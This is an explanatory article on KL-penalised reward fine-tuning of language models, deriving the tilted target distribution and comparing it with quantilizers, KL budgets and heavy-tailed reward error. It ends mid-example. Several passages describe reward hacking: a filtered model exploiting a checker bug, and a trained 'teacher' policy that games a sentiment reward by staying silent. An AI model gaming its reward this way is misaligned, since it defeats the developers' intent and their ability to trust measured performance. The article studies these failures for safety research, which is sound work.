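# Reverse-KL policy gradient and distribution matching as ways to train toward an exponentially tilted target

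## What distribution is reward training with a KL penalty meant to produce?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible piece of text and generates text by sampling from those probabilities. Developers usually train one in two stages, first fitting it to a very large body of existing text and then fine-tuning it so that it more often produces text that people, or an automatic checker, approve of. A common fine-tuning method gives each output a numerical score, the reward, and adjusts the model to raise the average reward while penalizing drift from the model as it was before fine-tuning. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers use this method in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward stands in for human preferences, and in reinforcement learning with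 verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer is right.

Reward training with a KL penalty has an exact ideal solution, which can be derived in a few lines of algebra. It is the original model's distribution with the probability of every output multiplied by an exponential function of its reward, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to one. Most practical training moves toward this tilted distribution by policy gradients, which sample outputs from the model and raise the probability of those that score well. Distribution matching methods instead start by writing down a target distribution and then fit the model to it. Both approaches can fail to reach the target, and they tend to do so in different ways.

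### Outputs, rewards and divergences

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) multiplies the probabilities of the tokens, each given the tokens before it, to get the probability of a whole text. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the model as a probability distribution over complete outputs. Here y is a complete output, such as an answer or a proof, and π(y) is the probability that the model produces it. There is a separate distribution for each prompt, but the formulas omit the prompt for readability.

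The reference model, a, is the model before fine-tuning. The policy, π, is the model in training, and it starts as a copy of a. ("Policy" is the word in reinforcement learning for a rule that picks actions; here the action is a whole output.)

The reward r(y) can come from people or from a program. Ziegler and colleagues asked human labellers to pick the best of four continuations of a text, then trained a second network, the reward model, whose scores predict those picks. For reasoning tasks, the reward comes from a verifier, which *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) defines as a function that returns 1 if a response to a prompt is correct and 0 if not. Its experiments use the proof checker Lean as the verifier. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the objectives in the two settings differ only in the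 source of the reward, so one derivation covers both.

The KL divergence from π to another distribution p is

KL(π‖p) = Σ π(y)·log[π(y)/p(y)],

where the sum runs over all outputs. In words: for each output, take the logarithm of how many times likelier it is under π than under p, then average over outputs drawn from π. The result is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. When p is a target that the policy should match, KL(π‖p) is the reverse KL, an average over the policy's own samples, and KL(p‖π) is the forward KL, an average over the target's samples.

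A coin flip shows how reverse and forward KL differ. If the target is a fair coin, p = (0.5, 0.5), and the policy is a biased one, π = (0.9, 0.1), then with natural logarithms the reverse KL is 0.9·log(1.8) + 0.1·log(0.2) ≈ 0.37, and the forward KL is 0.5·log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. If the policy becomes π = (1, 0), the reverse KL rises only to 0.69, but the forward KL becomes infinite, because the policy never produces tails, which make up half of the target's samples. If instead the target is (1, 0) and the policy is (0.9, 0.1), the forward KL is only 0.11, but the reverse KL is infinite. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the general rule that forward KL penalises the policy wherever the target has probability and the policy lacks it, while reverse KL penalises the policy only in regions where the policy itself puts probability.

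### The objective and the target inside it

Suppose a developer maximised average reward and nothing else. The best policy would then put all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, and if several outputs tied for first place, any mixture of them would do equally well. Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue that this is a flaw in the objective even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly, because nobody wants a language model that can write only one text. The usual remedy is to maximise

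J(π) = E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖a).

Here E_π[r] is the average reward of outputs sampled from π, and β, a positive number the developer picks, sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to encourage varied output and to keep the policy in the region where the learned reward model is still accurate. In their experiments on writing style, the labellers judged only style, and the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

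To see which policy maximises J, write the KL term out as an average over π:

J(π) = E_π[ r(y) − β·log(π(y)/a(y)) ].

Take β outside, and move the reward inside the logarithm, using r/β = log exp(r/β):

J(π) = β·E_π[ log( a(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / π(y) ) ].

The numerator, a(y)·exp(r(y)/β), is positive but does not sum to one. Call its sum Z, the partition function, and divide by it:

Z = Σ a(y)·exp(r(y)/β),  p_β(y) = a(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

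The distribution p_β is the tilted target. Since the numerator equals Z·p_β(y), the objective becomes

J(π) = β·E_π[ log Z + log(p_β(y)/π(y)) ],

and the average of the last logarithm is minus the reverse KL from π to p_β. So

J(π) = β·[ log Z − KL(π‖p_β) ].

The first term, log Z, depends on the reference model, the reward and β, but not on the policy, so training can raise J only by lowering KL(π‖p_β). That divergence is zero when π = p_β and positive otherwise, so p_β is the unique optimal policy, and the maximum value of J is β·log Z. The argument requires Z to be finite, which an upper bound on the reward guarantees.

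The identity still holds if π must come from a restricted family, such as the distributions that a particular neural network can represent. The member of the family with the highest J is the one with the lowest reverse KL to p_β. That member may still be far from p_β, which is one way mode collapse, the concentration of a policy on a few outputs, can arise. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* notes that many of the methods in use optimise only approximations of J. A given training run may therefore not reach the policy with the highest J.

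### Who noticed the target

Ziegler and colleagues gave the formula for the optimal policy in 2019, while testing their method on a known reward, a classifier's score for positive sentiment. They sampled many continuations from the reference model and reweighted them by exp(r/β) to estimate the best reward any policy could reach at a given KL divergence from the reference. They then compared this estimate with the rewards of policies they had trained, using a model with 124 million parameters. After two million training continuations, the policies still fell well short of the optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap. They could not make the comparison at large divergences because the reweighting would have needed too many samples.

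They gave no proof, and Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) remark in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* that the formula appeared there "without reference or derivation". They prove it themselves, show its connection to reverse KL, and conclude that maximising reward with a KL penalty is already a kind of distribution matching. However, the designer doesn't choose the target directly, because it is determined by the reward and by β, which is hard to interpret. Explicit distribution matching lets the designer specify the target, for instance by requiring that half of all generated texts mention women, which no reward assigned to one text at a time can express.

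The mathematics is much older than language models. In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) identifies it with the Gibbs variational principle of statistical physics and finds the same exponential solution in Todorov's (2007) and Kappen's (2005) work on control theory and in Ziebart's (2010) maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Dymetman concludes that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it. The identity is not in dispute, but researchers have argued since 2022 over how to interpret it.

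### The target as a Bayesian posterior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret p_β as a posterior given by Bayes' rule, under which the posterior probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood of the evidence. In their reading, the reference model is the prior and exp(r/β) is the likelihood.

Their derivation, for β = 1, treats each output y as "optimal" with probability exp(r(y)), which requires that the reward never be positive. Conditioning the reference model on the output being optimal gives a(y)·exp(r(y))/Z, where Z is the probability that a sample from the reference model is optimal. Jensen's inequality then gives log Z ≥ E_π[r] − KL(π‖a). The right-hand side is J, so maximising J tightens a lower bound on log Z. This is variational inference, which approximates a posterior that is hard to handle directly by the closest member of a family that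 is easier to handle. Any reward with an upper bound can be made to meet the sign condition by subtracting a constant, which rescales Z but leaves p_β unchanged.

On this reading, β sets how much weight the evidence gets. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a study of how to use language models safely as predictors, adopts this interpretation and explains that a strong penalty gives a small update from the pretrained model. As the penalty weakens, the update approaches one that treats the reward as absolute truth.

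The Bayesian interpretation is sometimes literally true. If r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, then p_β is the reference model conditioned on inoffensiveness. When r is a score fitted to labellers' choices, calling it "evidence" is more of a construction, because exponentiating the score is a modelling choice. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* more cautiously describes a generalised Bayes update with a pseudo-likelihood, which seems about right. Korbak, Perez and Buckley concede that their perspective gives little help in choosing settings such as β, and that it does not explain why average reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, as other researchers had found in practice.

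It is useful in practice because it separates two tasks that the formula for J combines: choosing a distribution that describes the wanted behaviour, and approximating that distribution. Either task can fail on its own, and the two failures have different remedies.

### Yes-or-no rewards and the filtered model

With a verifier the tilted target becomes simple enough to compute by hand. Call an output valid if it passes the check, and call the probability that a sampled output passes the validity of the model. Let A1 be the validity of the reference model and A0 = 1 − A1. Every valid output gets the same factor, e^(1/β), and every invalid one gets the factor 1, so Z = A0 + A1·e^(1/β) and

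validity of p_β = A1·e^(1/β) / (A0 + A1·e^(1/β)).

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), a paper on how reasoning models follow hints, proves that this kind of tilt multiplies the odds of passing by e^(1/β). The tilt doesn't change the relative probabilities among passing outputs or among failing ones.

Suppose the goal is 90% validity, which is odds of 9 to 1. A reference model with A1 = 0.5 has even odds, which must be multiplied by 9, so β = 1/log 9, about 0.455. A weaker model with A1 = 0.1 has odds of 1 to 9, which must be multiplied by 81, so β = 1/log 81, about 0.23. A model already at 90% needs no tilt, which corresponds to an infinite β. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works through these cases and concludes that developers would do better to specify the validity they want, estimate A1 from samples, and solve for β. Even within a single training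 run, the same β gives different target validities because the reference model is better at some prompts than at others. At β = 0.455, a prompt with 10% validity has a target of 50%, a prompt with 50% has a target of 90%, and a prompt with 90% has a target of almost 99%.

As β shrinks toward zero, the factor e^(1/β) grows without limit, so the probability of each invalid output under p_β goes to zero and that of each valid output goes to a(y)/A1. The limit is the filtered model p*, which is the reference model conditioned on passing the check. One could sample from p* by drawing outputs from the reference model and discarding every failure. Kruszewski and colleagues prove this limit and treat p* as the ideal result of training with a verifier, because it is always correct and keeps the relative probabilities that the reference model gave to correct answers.

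The KL penalty selects p* from the distributions that produce only valid outputs. Every such distribution q has the same average reward, 1, and satisfies KL(q‖a) = KL(q‖p*) + log(1/A1), so p* is the one closest to the reference model a. Letting β approach zero preserves this preference for p*, but setting β to zero removes it. With β = 0, a policy that always repeats one correct answer scores as well as p*. This matters in practice because some developers do train with β = 0, as Kruszewski and colleagues note.

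The forward KL from p* to p_β equals minus the logarithm of p_β's validity, so it shrinks to zero along with β. But the reverse KL from p_β to p* is infinite for every positive β, because p_β always leaves some probability on invalid outputs and p* leaves none. The reverse KL to p* is also infinite for any ordinary language model, since it gives nearly every string of tokens some probability. Dymetman concludes that p* can never serve directly as the target of a reverse-KL method. Such a method can target p_β for some small β, but targeting p* itself requires a different divergence.

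### A five-output example

Dymetman gives a miniature case with just five possible outputs. The reference model is a = (0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25), and the first three outputs are valid. That makes A1 = 0.5, and dividing the first three probabilities by 0.5 gives the filtered model, p* = (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0). The tilted targets lie between the two:

| Distribution | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 | Validity |
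|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.100 | 0.220 | 0.180 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 50% |
| Tilted target, β = 1 | 0.146 | 0.322 | 0.263 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 73% |
| Tilted target, β = 0.455 | 0.180 | 0.396 | 0.324 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 90% |
| Tilted target, β = 0.2 | 0.199 | 0.437 | 0.358 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 99% |
| Filtered model | 0.200 | 0.440 | 0.360 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

In every row, output 2 is 2.2 times as likely as output 1, the same ratio as in the reference model. No valid output becomes more than twice as likely as it was at the start. This ceiling is relevant to the sense in which the target is a limited optimiser.

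### Two KL divergences that are easy to confuse

The derivation began with one KL divergence and ended with another. KL(π‖a), the penalty, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and the developer puts it into the objective on purpose. KL(π‖p_β) measures how far the policy still is from the tilted target. Nobody writes it into the objective; it appears when one adds the reward to the penalty and rearranges. Korbak, Perez and Buckley warn explicitly that the two are different, and the five-output case shows by how much. At β = 0.455:

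| Policy | Average reward | KL to reference model | KL to tilted target | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Tilted target | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Filtered model | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| Output 1 only | 1.00 | 2.30 | 1.71 | −0.05 |

In ideal training, the divergence to the target falls to zero while the penalty rises from zero to a positive value. Ranking policies from highest to lowest J puts them in order of increasing divergence to the target, but not in order of divergence to the reference model.

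Writers call both the penalty, KL(π‖a), and the divergence to the target, KL(π‖p_β), "the reverse KL" because the policy comes first in each. But reversing the penalty to KL(a‖π) does not make training minimise the forward KL to the same target, because the penalty helps determine the target. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* stresses that the choice of regulariser fixes both the shape of the target distribution and the divergence that training implicitly minimises. With KL(a‖π) as the penalty, the best policy is no longer an exponential tilt of the reference model. Fitting p_β by forward KL requires keeping the target and changing the divergence to it, which means using an objective other than J.

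## In what sense is the tilted target a limited optimiser?

A policy that maximised reward alone could put all its probability on a single top-scoring output, whose score may come from an error in the reward. The tilted target raises reward while staying close to the reference model in three precise senses, each with a short proof.

### What the target guarantees

The first property is economy. Take any distribution q with the same average reward as p_β. Since J(q) = β·[log Z − KL(q‖p_β)] and J(p_β) = β·log Z, the two values differ by β·KL(q‖p_β). By the definition of J they also differ by β·[KL(q‖a) − KL(p_β‖a)], because the rewards cancel. Hence

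KL(q‖a) = KL(p_β‖a) + KL(q‖p_β).

The last term is positive unless q is p_β, so among all distributions with that average reward, the tilted target has the least KL from the reference model. In the five-output example, the target with 90% validity has a KL of 0.37 nats from the reference model (the nat is the unit of KL under natural logarithms). A policy that puts probability 0.9 on output 1 and 0.05 on each of the two invalid outputs has the same validity but a KL of 1.82 nats.

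The tilted target p_β is limited in how far it moves from the reference model, but it is fully optimised within that distance. Since p_β maximises J, no distribution with the same or a smaller KL from the reference model has a higher expected reward. If part of the reward is error, p_β still maximises the total reward at that KL, including the error.

The second property is a density-ratio cap, an upper limit on how many times more likely an output may become than it was under the reference model. Dividing the target by the reference model gives

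p_β(y)/a(y) = exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Z is a sum over all outputs, and those that score at least as well as y contribute at least exp(r(y)/β) times their total reference probability. The ratio of y's target probability to its reference probability, exp(r(y)/β)/Z, is therefore at most 1 divided by the probability that a sample from the reference model scores at least r(y). If 1% of reference samples score at least as well as y, the target can make y at most 100 times likelier, whatever β is. The bound is weak for rare, high-scoring outputs, since it rises to a million if only one sample in a million scores that well.

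With a yes-or-no reward, the ratio for a valid output is 1/(A1 + A0·e^(−1/β)), which is below both 1/A1 and e^(1/β) for every positive β. The e^(1/β) limit is tighter when the reference model rarely succeeds. At β = 0.455, no output becomes more than nine times as likely as it was under the reference model, however rare valid outputs are. More generally, if all rewards lie within a range of width w, no ratio exceeds e^(w/β). Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues recommend bounded rewards partly for this reason in *Interactions with other approaches*, a post based on *Conditioning Predictive Models*.

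The third property is preserved odds. Z cancels when one output's probability is divided by another's, leaving

p_β(y₁)/p_β(y₂) = [a(y₁)/a(y₂)]·exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

If two outputs have equal rewards, the exponential is 1, so the target keeps the reference model's proportions within any group of outputs that share a reward, as it does in the yes-or-no case. For example, if 30% of the reference model's correct proofs use induction, 30% of the target's correct proofs do too. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on a method for fine-tuning image generators, uses the same formula to explain reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in a reward. If two images are equally likely under the reference model but the worse one has a higher reward, the optimal policy produces the worse one more often.

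### Quantilizers

The density-ratio cap connects the tilted target to an older proposal for limiting AI systems. In a paper presented in 2016, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described the quantilizer, an agent that ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of some base distribution, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system asked to reduce cancer rates. Causing another fatal illness would lower the rates, but people hardly ever choose such actions, so a quantilizer would be unlikely to choose them either.

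Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the definition and proves the main lemma. A q-quantilizer gives zero probability to actions below the threshold and multiplies the probability of those above it by 1/q. (An action that straddles the threshold gets a smaller factor.) No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it was. Now let c(y) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying each action's probability by its cost and adding up gives

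expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q)·expected cost under the base distribution.

A 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The designer doesn't need to know the cost function, only that its average under the base distribution is low. This makes the theorem attractive for safety, because the most worrying costs are the ones nobody thought to put in the utility function.

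Taylor also proved that quantilizers have the highest expected utility among agents that never raise an action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q over the base distribution. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the guarantee fails if an agent exceeds this cap, because all the hidden cost might sit on the action whose probability it raised too far. The post also warns against imitating a quantilizer by choosing the single action with the highest sum of utility and a bonus for being likely under the base distribution. An agent that does this has no useful bound on its hidden cost. The KL-penalised objective J avoids this problem, at least at its ideal optimum, because it also includes the term −β·log π(y), which rewards spreading probability out.

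The filtered model p* is exactly a quantilizer with q = A1, because the valid outputs are the top fraction A1 of the reference distribution when outputs are ranked by a yes-or-no reward. For any non-negative cost, the expected cost under p* is therefore at most 1/A1 times the expected cost under the reference model. For a positive β, the tilted target is a mixture that samples from the reference model with probability 1/Z and from the filtered model otherwise. In the five-output example, Z is 5 at β = 0.455, so the target samples from the reference model with probability 1/5 and from the quantilizer with probability 4/5.

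Taylor's designer chooses q, but here the difficulty of the prompt determines it, so the guarantee is weakest on the prompts where the reference model most needs improvement. Suppose the reference model solves a hard problem honestly once in 1,000 attempts and passes by exploiting a bug in the checker once in 10,000. Then A1 is 0.0011, and the filtered model exploits the bug in 9% of its outputs. The cap holds and honest passes still outnumber dishonest ones 10 to 1, but a behaviour that was very rare is now common.

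Other limits come from Taylor's assumptions. The cost theorem requires that the part of value missing from the utility function can only be a cost. Carey shows that if this part can be arbitrarily good but its losses are limited, either plain imitation of the base distribution or plain optimisation gives the best guarantee. If it has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee, because rare large gains may be offsetting rare large losses in the base distribution, and selecting by utility could discard the gains while keeping the losses. MIRI notes that quantilizers also do badly in repeated games. If each decision can become at most ten times likelier, a particular sequence of five can become up to 100,000 times likelier. The tilted target applies one cap to a complete output, but the caps still multiply when a harmful plan runs over several separate outputs.

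Carey tested quantilizers on modified versions of three simulated tasks, two movement-control tasks and a pinball game, using human play as the base distribution. In all three, the reinforcement learner scored highly on the reward it was given but poorly on the true objective, and the quantilizers did better than the learner. One strict quantilizer, with q = 0.01, clearly beat plain imitation in one task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. These results offer modest support for the idea, and they come from small datasets and small networks.

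### Smooth tilts and hard thresholds

With graded rewards, the tilted target is no longer a quantilizer, because it favours higher rewards across the whole range, while a quantilizer ignores differences in reward above its threshold.

Suppose rewards under the reference model are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A 0.01-quantilizer has an average reward of about 2.67 and a KL of log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats from the reference model. A tilted target with the same average reward has a KL of only 3.6 nats, the lowest possible for that average. But the quantilizer makes no output more than 100 times as likely as it is under the reference model, while the tilted target makes an output with a reward of 5 about 17,600 times as likely, and this factor keeps growing with reward.

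The tilt gets the most reward for a given KL, and the quantilizer gets the most for a given ratio cap. Which is safer depends on what very high rewards mean. If they mostly indicate very good outputs, the tilt makes better use of them. If they usually reflect an error in the reward model, it is better to treat all outputs above some reward level alike, as the quantilizer does. Capping the reward at that level before tilting is a compromise, since every output above it gets the same factor.

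### A KL budget is weaker than a ratio cap

Developers often control the KL directly, by adjusting β to hold it near a chosen value or by stopping training when it reaches a set limit. Limiting the KL gives less protection than a ratio cap of apparently equal size.

Consider an event, such as the model producing some dangerous kind of output, with probability e^(−20) under the reference model, or about two in a billion. If a policy raises this probability to p, its KL from the reference model is at least

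p·log(p/e^(−20)) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − e^(−20))),

and it can have exactly this KL by leaving the proportions within the event and outside it unchanged. The expression is close to 20p minus a correction that never exceeds log 2. Setting it equal to 10 nats gives p ≈ 0.53. A budget of 10 nats therefore permits the policy to produce the dangerous output more than half the time. A ratio cap of e^10, about 22,000, holds the probability to e^10·e^(−20) = e^(−10), or about 0.000045.

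The cause is that KL averages the logarithm of the ratio. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compare it with the chi-squared divergence, another f-divergence, which averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. An output that has become a million times likelier enters the KL average as about 14 and the chi-squared average as about a million. Limiting the chi-squared divergence gives an intermediate degree of protection:

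| Limit on the policy | Highest possible probability of the event |
|---|---|
| KL divergence at most 10 nats | 0.53 |
| Chi-squared divergence at most e^10 − 1 | 0.0067 |
| Density ratio at most e^10 | 0.000045 |

Any policy that satisfies the ratio cap satisfies the other two limits, but not the other way round. Under a KL budget, making the event rarer in the reference model helps little. For a 10-nat budget to keep the event's probability under the policy below 1%, its probability under the reference model would have to be about e^(−1,000).

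All of these limits also assume one fixed reference model. Some developers train in stages and reset the reference to the current policy after each stage. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that k stages with penalty β have the same ideal optimum as a single stage with penalty β/k, because each stage multiplies in another factor of exp(r/β). Ten stages that each permit a tenfold increase in an output's probability together permit a ten-billion-fold increase. In the paper's experiments, however, resets led to higher true reward than a single stage did. The paper attributes this to training dynamics, since the ideal optimum cannot explain it.

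### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

The guarantees so far limit change from the reference model but provide little evidence about whether that change improves the outputs. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error, and examine what happens to V as a policy raises U under a KL penalty. They show that under some conditions V does not improve.

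The answer depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−ax) with a > 0. If rewards under the reference model are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL from the reference model. The proof is to move a small probability, c/t, onto outputs with reward above t, which adds at least about c to the average reward. The KL is roughly (c/t) log(1/p), where p is the reference model's probability of producing such outputs. With heavy tails, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the KL goes to zero as t increases.

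For instance, suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. Giving a probability of one in 10,000 to rewards above a million raises the average by more than 100 and adds about 0.003 nats of KL divergence. The other 9,999 in 10,000 outputs are distributed as before, so if the extreme rewards come from error, true value has barely changed. In the limit, the policy is no better than the reference model, which the paper calls catastrophic Goodhart. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it.) Heavy tails make Z infinite at every β, so in this case J has no maximum and the tilted target does not exist.

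The theorem for light-tailed errors is more encouraging. If the error X and the true value V are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper bound, then the true value of the optimal policy grows without limit as β goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail without independence. In their counterexample, the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of V, but is large only for outputs of middling value. Selecting for ever higher reward then picks out middling outputs with large positive errors. They concede that real errors probably depend on value, and they use this to explain why other researchers have seen true quality fall under heavy optimisation even though reward models appear to have light tails.

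Their own measurements support light tails. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, and 16,000 texts generated by a chat model with one of them. The scores mostly followed something close to a bell curve, with one ambiguous case on random tokens. They also searched for sequences with abnormally high scores. A model that produced the best of these in 1% of its outputs would need about 13 nats of KL and raise average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the space, so it can't rule out sequences that would raise average reward more for the same KL.

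A ratio cap would fix part of the problem, because average reward cannot grow without limit under a fixed cap, but it would not make the optimisation useful. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that samples outputs above a reward threshold, which amounts to a quantilizer. They find that with heavy-tailed independent error, average true value returns to its starting level as the threshold rises.

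Later work has mostly responded by adding assumptions or changing the penalty. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, by Mroueh and Nitsure, proves that if rewards under the reference model have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, the gain in reward is at most proportional to the square root of the KL. The tilted target attains this bound in the bell-curve example above. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with a Rényi divergence, which weights large ratios more heavily. This prevents unlimited reward growth for a class of distributions that includes some heavy-tailed ones, but the optimal policy is no longer an exponential tilt.

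Laidlaw and colleagues get a bound on true reward itself. Let ρ be the correlation between the reward in use and the true reward on outputs of the reference model, and measure each gain in standard deviations under that model. Then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ)·[gain in the reward in use − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the reference model. When the bracket is positive, true reward has definitely improved. In their language-model experiment, with a larger reward model standing in for the truth, median true reward was 16.37 for the reference model, 9.16 after training without a penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty. Having some penalty mattered enormously. The difference between the two penalties was smaller than the variation between runs with KL, so this experiment is weak evidence for switching.

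Most of this objection does not apply to yes-or-no rewards. They cannot be heavy-tailed, and if passing the check correlates positively with true value under the reference model, then valid outputs are better on average than outputs in general. The filtered model is then better on average than the reference model, and so is every tilted target between the two. Rare false passes are still a problem, and a serious one if a few of them are very harmful.

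### A reference model that is only an imitation

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, question how much safety comes from staying near the reference model. Staying near it is reassuring if it behaves like a trusted person, but a pretrained language model is a learned imitation of people. Training makes the imitator give reasonable probability to whatever people do, but it may also give reasonable probability to things people would never do. So a policy's KL divergence from the imitator can be small even when its divergence from the people being imitated is infinite.

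Their theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the trusted person acts and gives shorter programs more weight. For any hypothesis that fits the data, another program behaves identically until some simple, unprecedented event occurs, and then pursues reward. If the addition takes Δ extra bits of code, this program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Because the event has never happened, past data cannot distinguish the two programs. Once it happens, the imitator gives the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ), so a policy can adopt that behaviour for the rest of its life while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator within about Δ bits. More data reduces this problem extremely slowly, because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring.

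This reasoning bounds the density ratio as well as the KL. A quantilizer built on the same imitator would have the same weakness if its cap exceeded 2^Δ, so using a stricter divergence would not fix it. The argument assumes an imitator that no computer could run, a policy clever enough to find near-maximal reward, and a world in which near-maximal reward is bad. The extra code must also include a planning procedure, which probably takes hundreds of bits. The theorem is therefore more of a concern for KL budgets of that size, added up over a system's whole life, than for a single divergence of 10 nats.

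In the paper's experiment, a policy built on the language model Mixtral played a teacher and was rewarded for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. The policy's architecture limited the total KL to a small budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then also said nothing and an empty reply counted as neutral. Most of the KL came from the first few silences, after which the reference model was already likely to continue the pattern. With 10 nats, the same thing happened less completely. A language model judge preferred the reference model's teacher to the 20-nat teacher in 89% of comparisons.

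Cohen and colleagues doubt that the teacher keeps silent in even one in e^10 (about 22,000) real conversations of this sort, so the policy is probably farther from human behaviour than from the imitator. They did only a handful of training runs, and the results describe trained policies, which may differ from the exact tilted target at the same KL. Still, the experiment shows that 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation can permit very odd behaviour, even though either figure looks tiny when averaged over 256 tokens.

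Their proposed remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, a KL limit to this imitator is at least as strict as the same limit to the trusted person. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. They still prefer KL to a limit on total variation (the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event), because under that limit only reward-maximising actions gain probability, even when the reference model is perfect.

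### Three tests for a trained policy

These objections concern the target and the reference model. A trained policy may not share the target's limits, and the three properties can be used to test whether it does. With a yes-or-no reward, all three rely on log π(y) − log a(y), which anyone with access to both models can compute from their token probabilities. If π is the tilted target, this difference takes only two values for a given prompt, one for valid outputs and one for invalid ones.

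The test for economy compares the policy's KL from the reference model with the least KL possible at the policy's validity, μ. That minimum is μ·log(μ/A1) + (1 − μ)·log((1 − μ)/A0), and any excess is the policy's reverse KL to the tilted target with the same validity. Zero excess would also settle the other two tests, but a small excess would not. For example, a policy that moves one sample in 10,000 onto an output with reference probability 10^(−12) adds only about 0.002 nats, yet makes that output 100 million times likelier. The test for the density-ratio cap therefore has to check that no individual output or kind of output is more than 1/A1 times as likely as under the reference model.

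The test for preserved odds checks whether valid outputs have kept their proportions. In the five-output example, the policy (0.20, 0.34, 0.36, 0.05, 0.05) has 90% validity, respects the twofold cap and has an excess KL of only 0.007 nats, but it makes output 2 only 1.7 times as likely as output 1, compared with 2.2 times under the reference model. Much larger distortions would break the cap. If a policy with validity μ respects the cap, the valid outputs it produces must together hold at least a share μ of the filtered model's probability. Such a policy with 90% validity therefore cannot have collapsed onto a few answers unless the filtered model was already concentrated on them.

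## How does the reverse-KL policy gradient work, and how can it miss the target?

Policy-gradient training raises J by making many small changes to the policy's parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network that determine its probabilities. Each change follows an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which J rises fastest. Any step that raises J also lowers the policy's reverse KL to the tilted target. The method is appealing largely because it needs neither samples from the target nor the value of Z.

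### The update

Write R(y) = r(y) − β·log(π(y)/a(y)), so that J is the average of R over the policy's samples. A change in the parameters affects this average in two ways. It alters how often the policy produces each output, and it alters R itself, because R contains π(y). With ∇ for the gradient with respect to the parameters,

∇J = E_π[R(y)·∇log π(y)] + E_π[∇R(y)].

The first term comes from the identity ∇π = π·∇log π, which turns a sum over all possible outputs into an average over samples. The second term equals −β·E_π[∇log π(y)], which is zero because Σ π(y)·∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇Σ π(y), and the probabilities always sum to one. Korbak and colleagues point out that the second term does not vanish for every reward that depends on the policy, but it does for the KL penalty. Training can therefore treat R as an ordinary reward. R is called a pseudo-reward because it takes the place of the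 reward but changes with the policy.

For the same reason, subtracting a constant from R leaves the average gradient unchanged. This constant is called a baseline, and a well-chosen one makes the gradient estimate much less noisy. The usual choice is the average pseudo-reward. The pseudo-reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. Each update samples some outputs from the policy, computes the advantage of each, and changes the parameters to raise the log-probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lower it for the others.

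Take the slightly distorted policy from the five-output example, (0.20, 0.34, 0.36, 0.05, 0.05), at β = 0.455:

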